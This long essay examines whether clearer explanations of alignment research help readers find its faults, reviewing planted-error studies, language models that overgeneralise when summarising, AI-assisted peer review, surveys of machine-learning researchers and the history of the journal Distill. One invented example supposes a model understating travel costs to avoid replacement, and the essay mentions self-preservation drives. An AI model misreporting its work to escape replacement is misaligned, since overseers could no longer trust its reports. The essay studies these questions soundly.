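Suppose 100 people read a difficult paper. Forty understand it, half of those check it, and 30% of the checkers find the fault, which makes six people. A distillation doubles the number who understand to 80, but only a quarter of them check the argument because it now seems obvious. That again gives 20 checkers, six of whom find the fault. If half had still checked, twelve would have found it. When the checkers' success rate stays the same, an explanation leads more people to find the fault only if the number who understand rises by a larger factor than the share of them who check falls.

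Checks might also succeed more often, since a missing step is easier to see in three pages than in fifty. The experiments on clarity do not measure this, but they do give some reason to worry about how much readers check. People who trust their own first impression and feel no need for an expert probably check less.

A planted-error test by Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues shows how much a reader's attitude may matter. They sent each reviewer one of two versions of an invented medical paper, which differed only in whether the study had a positive result or found no difference. Each version contained five subtle errors, according to Science News' *Journal bias*. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* reports that reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one. They also scored the identical methods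 section higher in the positive version, 8.24 against 7.53.

Emerson and colleagues' reviewers rated the methods more highly in the version where they found fewer errors. That experiment varied the result and not the writing, but if clear prose also makes readers more favourable, the economists in Feld's experiment may have given the clearer papers higher ratings while noticing fewer of their errors. Their ratings can't rule this out.

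### Readers of alignment research

All of these experiments gave people a text to read, so they provide little evidence about people who would have given up on a harder one. In the earlier example of 200 possible critics, the whole gain came from 60 people who would read a 15-hour explanation but not the 40-hour original. Distillation could therefore produce more critics even if each reader became slightly less careful. The evidence on whether easier texts attract more interest is mixed. Jargon reduced interest in the American experiment, but the Cologne viewers were equally interested in learning more whichever video they saw.

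The results from lay readers probably apply best to people outside the field who read about alignment. Shulman considers jargon appropriate for scientific audiences, who already know the terms. But alignment draws on several disciplines, so a machine-learning engineer may be an expert on the subject of one post and close to a lay reader of the next. An engineer who has never studied measure theory could easily become overconfident after reading an easy-to-read introduction to infra-Bayesianism.

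The economists in Feld's experiment are more like technical readers, but they were skimming. Their behaviour is a reasonable guide to how a researcher decides in a few minutes whether a forum post deserves attention, and perhaps to how machine-learning researchers rate alignment essays. It is a poor basis for predicting what the same researcher would conclude after studying the argument for several days.

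The medical reviewers were looking for faults in papers, which is the most relevant task here, but the faults were of familiar kinds. Anyone trained to assess clinical trials knows to ask about randomisation. Experimental alignment papers have similar standard weaknesses, such as an unfair comparison with an older method. Readers have no such list of weaknesses to check in a conceptual argument about the goals of future AI systems, so they might find an even smaller share of its faults. Authors' reputations may also affect how many faults readers find, since most readers of an alignment post can see who wrote it. The organisers of a trial listed on MedPath expected reviewers to find fewer planted errors when they could see that a paper came from prominent authors.

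The experiments also tested much smaller changes than distillation as Olah and Carter describe it. Feld's editors had instructions not to change the content, and the jargon researchers changed the vocabulary. Reworking the ideas themselves could have a far larger effect on what readers notice, for better or worse.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomises the clarity of a text and then counts the faults that readers find:

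| Experiment | What differed between versions or groups | What the researchers measured | Outcome level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feld and colleagues | Language editing | Ratings of quality | None |
| Freeling and colleagues | Quality of writing in abstracts | Understanding and confidence | Comprehension |
| Armstrong | Difficulty of the prose | Ratings of competence | None |
| Bullock and colleagues | Jargon | Ease of processing and resistance to persuasion | None |
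| *When science becomes too easy* | Popular or expert articles | Agreement and confidence | None |
| Schroter and colleagues | Training | Planted errors found | Fault-finding |
| Emerson and colleagues | Positive or neutral result | Planted errors found and ratings | Fault-finding |

Planted-error tests are uncommon even in research on peer review. Only two of the 22 randomised trials in the systematic review *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* used invented manuscripts with added errors.

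The experiment could use existing methods. Stetson University's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car* (2026) describes a study by Olivia Bullock in which more than 1,000 people read expert testimony from a fictional fraud trial, in either technical or plain language. Researchers could plant the same mistakes in both versions of a text like this and count how many each group of readers found. Some suitable material already exists. Researchers prepared five medical manuscripts with ten deliberate errors in each for *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*.

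An experiment on alignment writing would have to compare an original argument with a real distillation of it, and include some sound arguments so that readers who object to everything do not score well. The hardest part would be keeping the planted error the same in both versions, because a good distiller might fix it without noticing or make it obvious by giving it its own paragraph. Someone other than the distiller would need to confirm that the error was still there. The researchers would also have to decide in advance whether exposing the error counts as changing the test or as what a good explanation should do.

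## What changes when language models write the explanations

A distiller may need weeks to turn fifty pages of mathematics into three, but a language model can produce three pages in a minute. Researchers neglect distillation mainly because it takes so much time, and that reason no longer applies if a first explanation takes almost no time. The reader can also ask the model to define a term, give an example or go over a step again.

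Somebody still has to check whether the explanation is faithful to the original. A human distiller who knows the work does much of this while writing, but readers usually have to check a model's explanation themselves. Suppose a distiller spends 50 hours on an explanation that people can trust, while a model's explanation takes no human time to write but each reader needs 3 hours to compare it with the original. The model's explanation takes more time in total once 17 people have checked it, and with 100 readers the checking takes 300 hours. If one competent person instead spent 10 hours correcting the model's text and then published it, most of that time would be saved. This can't happen in private chats, because each reader gets a different text and nobody benefits from anyone else's corrections. Many readers will skip the check, especially if the easiness effect makes them feel they don't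 need it.

A person explaining an argument might find an error while restating it. Having a language model write the explanation removes that check. An author can now publish a clear account of an idea without working out how to explain it.

### Claims that grow in the summary

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models, mostly of abstracts from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader: replacing a result about particular people with a statement about a whole category, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into advice. The odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts.

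In 48% to 61% of its summaries of medical abstracts, depending on the instructions, ChatGPT-4o introduced a broad conclusion that the original lacked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8% to 26%, and none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the originals. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, although it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of 100 medical articles that experts had written for doctors with summaries by three OpenAI and DeepSeek models. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion.

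One of the abstracts concluded that weekly dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". Side effects discovered after two years would refute the summary but not the trial's conclusion.

An invented case shows how this could affect criticism of alignment research. A researcher has one model book 100 business trips, and warns it each time that an agent that overspends will be replaced. The researcher reports that this model, given this warning, understated the total cost of 18 trips. A chatbot summarises the paper as "AI agents lie about their spending to avoid being replaced". The summary omits the model, the warning and the number of trips, and adds a motive. A critic who has read only the summary gives 500 bookings to three other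 models, without the warning, and finds every total correct. The critic publishes these results as a rebuttal. The data are good, but the researcher made no claim about those models or about agents that had received no warning.

The original experiment might also have a real fault. Say the budget was in dollars and the fares in euros. A model that added up the euros as if they were dollars would report too low a total without any deception. Both currencies appear in the paper's description of the setting, which the summary left out, so the critic could not have noticed the fault.

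Human authors drop qualifiers too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) audited abstracts of papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of them drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Even a faithful summary of such an abstract would mislead a critic. Summaries that rely on abstracts may also overstate certainty. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had one model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate the strength of papers' main results, and the model usually rated a result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section.

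Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that Peters and Chin-Yee measured wording, not exaggeration. Abstracts are unusually cautious, researchers routinely go further in their discussion sections, and people expect a summary to do some interpreting. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that confident language does not show that a claim is overstated. This is a reasonable defence of summaries for people who just want to know what a study means, but it works less well for critics, who have to know exactly what the author claimed.

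### Newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee finished their tests in March 2025, and companies have since replaced the models tested. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on their own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models did not reliably make the same errors. Grawitch calls the result anecdotal, and a test on one article is weak evidence.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate how widely one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine applied and how credible they were. Laypeople gave higher ratings than psychologists and biomedical researchers, and both models gave higher ratings than laypeople. Only 6% of the people chose a bare statement such as "XYZ is an effective treatment" as the best way to report a typical positive result, but ChatGPT-5 chose it 52%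 of the time. DeepSeek, like most of the people, preferred "this study suggests". A model may therefore broaden a claim when explaining it, and a lay reader may then broaden it further.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that models changed how certain a text sounded even when their version was about as long as the original, so shortening a text is not the only cause of such changes. When models rewrote medical reports several times, a standard measure of similarity in meaning stayed high, so an automatic check using this measure could easily miss the change in certainty.

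The most recent evidence comes from *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), which asked six current systems from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The right answer was no, because the questions came from newly accepted conference papers that had appeared after the models' training and that their searches could not find. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it was right 98% of the time. But in ordinary prose, it plainly called the question open only 8% of the time, and it tended to describe related papers as having already done most of the research. Of 43 claims that a cited paper answered or nearly answered a question, 34 were wrong.

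Two AI models classified the answers, and 40 questions is a small sample. But the error could discourage a critic who wonders whether an alignment result holds for other models. The critic might ask a chatbot, be told that a related paper has more or less covered the question, and drop the idea.

### Can models do the checking?

Zyskind also found a partial remedy. When the models checked the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. Building each answer from these checks and the yes-or-no judgement raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Some of the checking of explanations could therefore also take little effort, if somebody sets it up.

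Models can also look for faults in the research itself. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found about a third of the major errors in their test, though with different papers and errors. Systems also differed widely in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Two freely available models built for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors, while the best systems, including ones based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, found more than half of even the subtle ones.

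Litvak's systems together caught 93 errors, and all seven they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A lost qualifier is also an omission. A model given only the summary may well miss it, but one that compares the summary with the original can detect it more easily.

Consulting several models may help readers less than Litvak's result suggests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges that made the same mistakes so often that it was worth about two independent votes. The two results are compatible because Litvak counted an error as caught if any system found it, whereas a vote requires most of the judges to be right. Combining every system's list of errors also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

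Someone has to separate those false alarms from the real errors. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes that an AI checker had reported in 60 published AI papers. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of the errors that had been planted. Results in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) were more uneven. GPT-5 found three errors in cancer research papers that the human evaluator had missed, but only one of the four that the human had found, and two other models repeated errors that they had made up or distorted. A reader who sends an author such a list without being able to tell which errors are real is not a capable critic.

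### Fluent prose as a sign of quality

Readers who can't check everything in a paper have traditionally used its writing as one quick sign of its quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They built a detector for abstracts probably written with a model's help, and measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its words and sentences. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers written without a model, but a lower chance among papers written with one. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

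Complex prose by this measure is hard to read, but the result for human authors can be consistent with Feld's experiment, in which economists preferred papers that editors had made slightly easier to read. Feld's editors reworded the same papers, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues compared different papers, and a more ambitious subject may need longer words.

Kusumegi and colleagues say they can't establish causes. They ran their detector only on abstracts, and it probably misses heavily edited text. Authors with weaker results may also be more inclined to use a model. The data predate today's much better models, so the pattern could have strengthened or vanished since. If it still holds, polished writing is a poor guide to which papers deserve a close reading.

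Readers also have more papers to choose from. Authors who started using language models then posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the repository. Olah and Carter would call much of this noise. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers will fall back on authors' reputations and institutions, which would make it harder for an unknown critic to be taken seriously.

### Models as tutors

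The same data give some support to a more hopeful view. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, people who arrived at a large preprint repository from Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to people who came from Google. They also opened newer and less cited work, though nobody tested whether they understood what they opened. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that models could help outsiders get past a discipline's jargon. An engineer who gives up on infra-Bayesianism at the first mention of measure theory could use that kind of help.

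*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes the view, held by some researchers, that models already summarise better than people do. The main grounds it reports for that view are that readers often prefer machine-written summaries and that these contain fewer hallucinations than human ones. But people often add outside material on purpose, to give context, while models more often make it up, so counting both as hallucinations is unfair to people. Adding the right context is also a large part of a distiller's job.

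*Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) proposes "cognitive compilers", tools that translate technical research into more accessible forms. Researchers would build interactive diagrams and other explanatory parts that anyone could cite and embed in a new paper, and readers would add comments directly to the text. One person's correction to a shared part improves the explanation for everyone, unlike a correction made in a private chat. Oderinwale expects clearer ideas to let readers "critically engage", and wants projects to measure how much readers' comprehension improves. But making it easy to comment may not be enough. Oderinwale notes that the website alphaXiv lets readers comment on papers but most have no comments, and suggests that researchers may fear for their reputations if they criticise their peers.

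Whether a tutor makes readers more critical probably depends on how much of the thinking they do themselves. *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (Fang, Xu et al., 2025) describes an interface that shows readers a question about each section of a paper. Readers answer first, then see answers from one or more AI agents and can revise their own. In a two-week study of 46 junior researchers, those who had agents scored significantly higher for critical thinking than those who read without them. This is the best sign so far that a model need not make its readers complacent, but a critical-thinking score doesn't show whether they found real faults.

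### Better reviews at ICLR 2025

In a much larger experiment, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025) randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive comments from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions the submission had already answered and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore its suggestions, and authors never saw them.

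Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the system's benefit, because the sample included only reviews whose authors had adopted most of the suggestions. The feedback also led to slightly longer discussions between authors and reviewers. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between papers with at least one review selected for feedback (32.3%) and the rest (30.8%).

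The trial shows that a model can help people express criticism more usefully. It does not show that they found more faults, since Thakkar and colleagues designed the system to improve existing comments, not suggest new ones. The system's corrections of misunderstandings come closest to distillation. One reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama, and the system pointed out that the paper seemed to report this already. The reviewer then asked about a newer version of Llama on a particular dataset, which the authors could not answer by pointing to their paper. Such corrections were rare because the system had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it.

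### Faults found with a model's help

An older experiment, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), did count the flaws that people reported with a model's help. People judged model-written answers to short tasks, and they reported flaws in 54% of the answers when working alone and in 78% when they could see a model's critiques. Most of the critiques they wrote with this help drew on the model's, and they edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. The experiment therefore shows that people will adopt a model's criticisms, whereas an explanation would have to help them find their own.

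No study seems to have measured how many real faults people find in a piece of research after a model has explained it to them. The planted-error test, which nobody has yet run on distillations, could measure this if the researchers also gave some readers a chatbot to question about the paper. They would need to record separately any objection to a claim the paper doesn't make, because otherwise the critic who tested the wrong three models would count as a success.

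## How machine-learning researchers responded to alignment writing

Machine-learning researchers already have much of the technical knowledge that a critic of alignment research needs, which makes them an obvious audience for distillation. Several surveys have covered their responses to alignment writing or the arguments in it. Most recorded whether the researchers liked the arguments, agreed with them or knew the terms, but those answers don't show whether a researcher could find a fault in the arguments.

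### Eight introductions in 2022

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, reported a small pilot study of authors selected at random from the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. About 28 people read or watched eight introductions to AI safety in a fixed order. The suggested times add up to three and a half hours. Respondents rated each introduction from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings into one ranking:

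| Rank | Author | Subject | Place in reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Styles of thinking about future AI systems | 3 |
| 2 | Vael Gates | What AI researchers think about AI risk | 7 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | Why language researchers should engage with safety | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | John Schulman | Frequent arguments about alignment | 8 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell | A short overview of the problem | 1 or 2 |
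| 6 | Paul Christiano | Directions in alignment research | 6 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | Why alignment could be hard with deep learning | 5 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | The case that power-seeking AI is an existential risk | 4 |

Researchers liked Steinhardt's blog posts and Gates's talk most, with average scores of 5.7 and 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A commenter calculated that a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time if researchers in general liked the two equally, so their order could easily have been reversed. The calculation treated the ratings as coming from two separate groups, although the same people gave both. Carlsmith's talk came last for liking and informativeness, and near the bottom for agreement. Cotra's essay scored just as badly for agreement, but readers found it about as informative as Russell's and Schulman's, so they could apparently learn from a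 text they disagreed with.

Gates and Burns posted these results in December 2022, within weeks of the release of ChatGPT, and researchers may react differently now. The respondents were also unusual, because although Gates and Burns approached researchers at random, most would not spend three and a half hours on introductions to another field.

### Complaints and criticisms

Respondents also wrote comments, and Gates and Burns listed five recurring criticisms. They were mostly about who was speaking, the kind of argument and the lack of evidence:

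| Criticism | Kind of objection | Could clearer writing remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Readers wanted to hear from AI researchers | To the author | No, though a different author might |
| The approach was too philosophical | Partly to style, partly to method | Only if the argument also works in technical terms |
| The text dwelt on existential risk or on fears | To tone or to the topic itself | It could change the tone |
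| The text was speculative, not realistic | Substantive | It could show which claims are guesses, but not make them firmer |
| There was too little empirical evidence | Substantive | Only if evidence existed and the writer had left it out |

None of the five is clearly a misunderstanding, which is some evidence against the view that clearer explanations would answer most objections. But people rarely list their own misunderstandings when asked what is wrong with a text, and asking them to rate its informativeness does not test whether they understood it. One commenter who had skimmed the full answers thought many respondents knew the basic ideas about AI safety and rejected them for reasons they had not fully spelled out.

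Even the substantive objections are too general for the author to answer. "This is speculative" could apply to every paragraph of a text about future technology. A capable critic would have to say something like "you assume that a system will keep pursuing the same goal in situations it never met in training, and you cite no experiment that shows this". The author could then cite an experiment or concede the point. A clearer text might make the assumption easy to find and so help a reader raise the second objection instead of the first, even if the reader's overall opinion stayed the same.

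### Clarity, content or familiarity

Gates and Burns concluded that respondents preferred technical writing aimed at a machine-learning audience and usually written by machine-learning researchers. They recommended producing more short technical primers, published papers and collections of problems that such researchers could start on immediately. This advice may help attract readers, but it does not explain why respondents preferred those texts.

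Respondents may have preferred the popular pieces because texts in their own vocabulary were easier to follow. They may also have been reacting to the content. A commenter pointed out that some of the popular pieces argued less forcefully for existential risk, while the unpopular essays by Cotra and Carlsmith were perhaps the most direct about it. If respondents disliked the conclusion, a clearer version of Carlsmith's talk could have scored just as badly, or worse.

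Respondents could also see who had written each piece, and may have trusted people from their own field. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gates, who was not a machine-learning researcher, came second with a talk about what such researchers think. Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, came sixth. The fixed order could have mattered too, because everyone saw Carlsmith's case for serious risk before Cotra's and may have judged hers in light of his.

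Feld and colleagues avoided most of these problems by showing economists the same papers in two versions. A similar test would give some researchers Carlsmith's original argument and others a technical rewrite with the same premises and conclusion, and would vary the author's name separately. Until someone runs this test, the pilot is weak evidence that explaining alignment more clearly would make machine-learning researchers like it more.

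### Knowing the terms

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the largest survey of familiarity with alignment ideas among these sources. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship programme that Field also attended.

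Respondents said how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. The percentages who had never heard of a term, or had only heard of it, were:

| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise systems more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to adopt the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation | 63% |
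| Coherent extrapolated volition | What people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to model how many variables depend on their neighbours | 41% |

Almost everyone knew the other two machine-learning terms. The abstract of Field's paper overstates how unfamiliar instrumental convergence was. It says 21% had heard of the term, but the body of the paper gives 21% as the share who knew it well or fairly well.

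People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what the term means. Many people who train models every day have likewise minimised empirical risk without calling it that. Field's results show that many experts would need terms defined to read the alignment literature, but they don't show how many would struggle with its arguments.

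Field also found that respondents who knew the terms worried more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. That 15% is about four people, and the familiar group probably included many of the safety researchers, who would know the term and doubt the off-switch because of their work. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

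The survey records the same answer from people who agree with the sentence about turning AIs off for different reasons. One respondent might never have met the argument that a system has a reason to prevent this, and clear writing could inform them. Another might know the argument but think that engineers can build a switch the system cannot reach, which is an objection that deserves an answer.

### Each side suspects the other of ignorance

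Field suggests from these correlations that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. By contrast, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 671 machine-learning researchers in 2023 how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Both explanations could be partly right, since someone can know the AI safety literature without knowing the machine-learning literature, or the reverse, but neither survey tested respondents' understanding.

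Some evidence from other surveys is consistent with Field's suggestion. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which re-examined a survey by Grace's group, found that researchers who had thought more about human-level AI and its effects on society were more concerned about existential risk. But people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject, so this doesn't show that learning the arguments made them worry.

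*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree investigate the reasons together. After 22 forecasters and experts worked together in April and May 2023, their estimates of the risk were still far apart, at 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. If ignorance explained most of the disagreement, long discussion should have brought the two groups together. The participants were not ordinary machine-learning researchers, but the result makes it hard to believe that a good introduction would settle the matter for most people.

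Researchers can also accept an argument without acting on it. Grace and colleagues showed respondents a summary of Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% said the problem it describes was very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. They may have thought the danger was distant. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that human-surpassing AI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Explaining Russell's argument again would not answer that objection, which is about timing.

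### Persuading readers and equipping them to criticise

Russell's argument illustrates the difference between finding a text compelling, understanding it and being able to criticise it. Someone finds the argument compelling if it seems likely to be right. Someone who understands it can work out a new example, such as a company telling an AI to minimise complaints and the AI disabling the complaints form. A critic might argue that an AI trained on a vast amount of human writing could infer what the company meant, and then say what behaviour would show that it had. A person can make this criticism and still find the argument compelling, and many people find an argument compelling without being able to work out a new example or criticise it.

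In one survey, newcomers became more convinced of the danger from AI and more confident in their views, but the survey did not test whether they had become better critics. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction and Kestin put counterarguments to him, including one about the advantages of training on human data. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar disaster rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 with a little prior knowledge, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and their confidence rose more than any other group's. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

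This was a general audience that had chosen to attend, and people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Two experts are too few to show a trend. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to engage with the counterarguments. That is possible, but nobody asked the two what had changed their minds. They might have spotted a fault in Soares's case or just disliked the talk. The newcomers' greater confidence could reflect a better grasp of the subject or something like the easiness effect.

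Field randomly assigned experts to read one of four short passages: Russell's essay, a vivid forecast of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, or a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. None of the passages had a statistically significant effect on their beliefs. Only 87 people continued past the reading, around 22 per passage, and each spent less than five minutes on it, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

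Field then asked what respondents found most implausible or problematic about the reading, a question that comes closer than any rating to testing whether they could find faults in it. One replied, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to extrapolating from a graph because a trend can reach a plateau, as the shrinking of transistors eventually must. This respondent identified a step in the reasoning, and the author could answer with reasons to expect the trend to continue. A third complained that the United States was copying Europe's restrictions on AI, which is an objection to policy rather than to a forecast. Field published a selection of these answers without grading them.

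No survey appears to have compared people's exposure to alignment arguments with the quality of their objections. Field's survey asked about both, so its responses could be used for a first comparison. Independent judges who don't know how familiar each respondent was with AI safety could grade whether each objection addresses a claim in the passage and gives a reason the author would have to answer. The question about objections was optional, so the sample would be small and over-represent people with something to say.

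A commenter on the 2022 pilot raised a more basic problem with measuring how compelling the texts were. The commenter thought it risky to assume that the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work. If an argument has a false premise, the most persuasive introduction is the one that best hides that premise. A text that made the premise obvious would help readers more but get lower agreement ratings, because they could see the problem. Ratings could also encourage writers to leave out disputed claims. A machine-learning researcher might then enjoy and agree with a primer on present-day failures of AI systems without learning what Carlsmith's argument for existential risk is, let alone what is wrong with it.

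## Two journals that tried to support explanation

An author who spends 50 extra hours explaining a result saves other people time but gets little in return. A journal might change that by publishing the explanation as research, so that its author can list it when applying for jobs. Olah and Carter founded Distill partly on this theory, which its editors gave up after four years. A second journal, *The Alignment Journal*, is trying something different. It pays its reviewers, and one of them writes a short public guide to each paper it accepts. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that the journal was open to all submissions.

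### Distill's theory of academic credit

Carter and Olah launched Distill in March 2017 with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research (the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator) and others. It was an independent organisation with a steering committee of leading figures from machine learning and interface design. Its founders planned a journal, prizes for outstanding work and tools for making interactive articles.

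A Distill article was a web page that readers could experiment with. Michael Nielsen, a member of the steering committee, hoped for articles that combined explanation, code, data and interactive pictures, so that readers could change a model, test a hypothesis and see the result at once. An early article by Gabriel Goh used diagrams with adjustable settings to explain momentum, a way of speeding up training by carrying part of each step over into the next.

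Such a diagram might help readers find faults in an argument as well as follow it, since they can try cases that the author never discussed. But the diagram can only show cases that the author's program covers. In the earlier example of the robot and its off-switch, a slider for the reward would help readers see why the robot has no motive to disable the switch, though no setting of the slider would show them the cable in the wall.

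Carter and Olah argued that existing venues could not display interactive work and did not focus on it. As a result, many significant contributions did not count as "real academic contributions", and their authors missed out on academic support. Distill therefore had the usual features of a journal, including a serial number and registration with CrossRef, which keeps permanent identifiers for papers. Nielsen expected that a listing in Google Scholar would help authors get credit. That credit would presumably encourage more researchers to write explanations.

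Distill published few articles. ML Anthology's *Distill 2017* lists five papers for that year, including the essay on research debt. The identifier of Distill's closing notice ends in 31. If the editors numbered publications in order, they had issued about 30 in some five years. The true total would be higher if one number covers a whole series of articles, as it may.

### Why the editors stopped

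Distill (2021) announced on 2 July that the journal would take a year off and might extend the break indefinitely. In the notice, drafted by Olah and three colleagues, the editors said they no longer believed in the theory of credit because publication in Distill did not seem to make much difference to how institutions judged unconventional work. More liberal institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and publication in Distill did not persuade conservative ones. Interactive articles also took a great deal of effort, and few people had both the scientific and the design skills to make them. The editors concluded that these problems held authors back more than the lack of a venue did.

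The notice is stronger evidence about how much effort explanations take than about how much credit they earn. The editors had seen the effort for themselves, but they had not surveyed hiring committees. They also would have heard little from researchers who never considered writing an explanation because it would not get them a job.

For some early articles, the volunteer editors gave more than 50 hours of help with diagrams, writing style and presentation, which they compared to writing a short article of their own. By Olah and Carter's own arithmetic, this help was worthwhile. Fifty hours is 180,000 seconds, so an article with 100,000 readers, about as many as Olah's average blog post, would make up for the time if it saved each reader 1.8 seconds. But the savings went to readers, and Distill had only moved part of the authors' work to editors, who did it on top of their regular jobs.

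The Distill editors found that their help often came too late, because authors had already settled an article's foundations by the time they submitted it. The editors also could not choose authors whose interests matched their own, or limit how many they took on. After championing an author for weeks, an editor still had to accept or reject the article. Some authors offered their editors co-authorship, which would have rewarded the work but made the editors judges of their own papers. An editor who helps rebuild an argument may well find its errors, but will probably be reluctant to reject the article afterwards.

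Some people accused the editors of using the journal to promote themselves. Three of the five 2017 papers that ML Anthology lists have Olah or Carter as an author. The editors defended this by saying that few people enjoy making interactive explanations, so the same people tend to write and edit them. Still, they kept several of their own articles out of the journal, although they thought readers would have found them valuable.

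Several volunteers burned out. The Distill editors blamed conflicting goals, such as mentoring people and rejecting them, and standards they could not sustain. They had wanted a quick and helpful review process, but it became slower and more like a typical journal's. They considered handing Distill to someone else but decided to preserve its character instead. They also worried that a half-hearted Distill might discourage others from starting something better. Paid staff could have relieved the exhaustion, but the staff would still have had to judge the authors they helped.

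The editors also had doubts about peer review, including how well it catches errors. Most papers interest only a few researchers, often the same ones editors ask to review them. Reviewers had been willing to spend "orders of magnitude more energy" on discussion articles, such as the debate Distill published in 2019, because the paper mattered to them and their comments counted as a scientific contribution. The editors suggested concentrating review on important and controversial papers. They gave no figures for the extra effort, and people who join a public debate are probably already more motivated than the average reviewer.

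### What came after Distill

The notice allowed papers already under review to go ahead and existing series to continue. ML Anthology's yearly lists for the journal stop at 2021. The notice was still online in August 2026, more than five years after the one-year break began.

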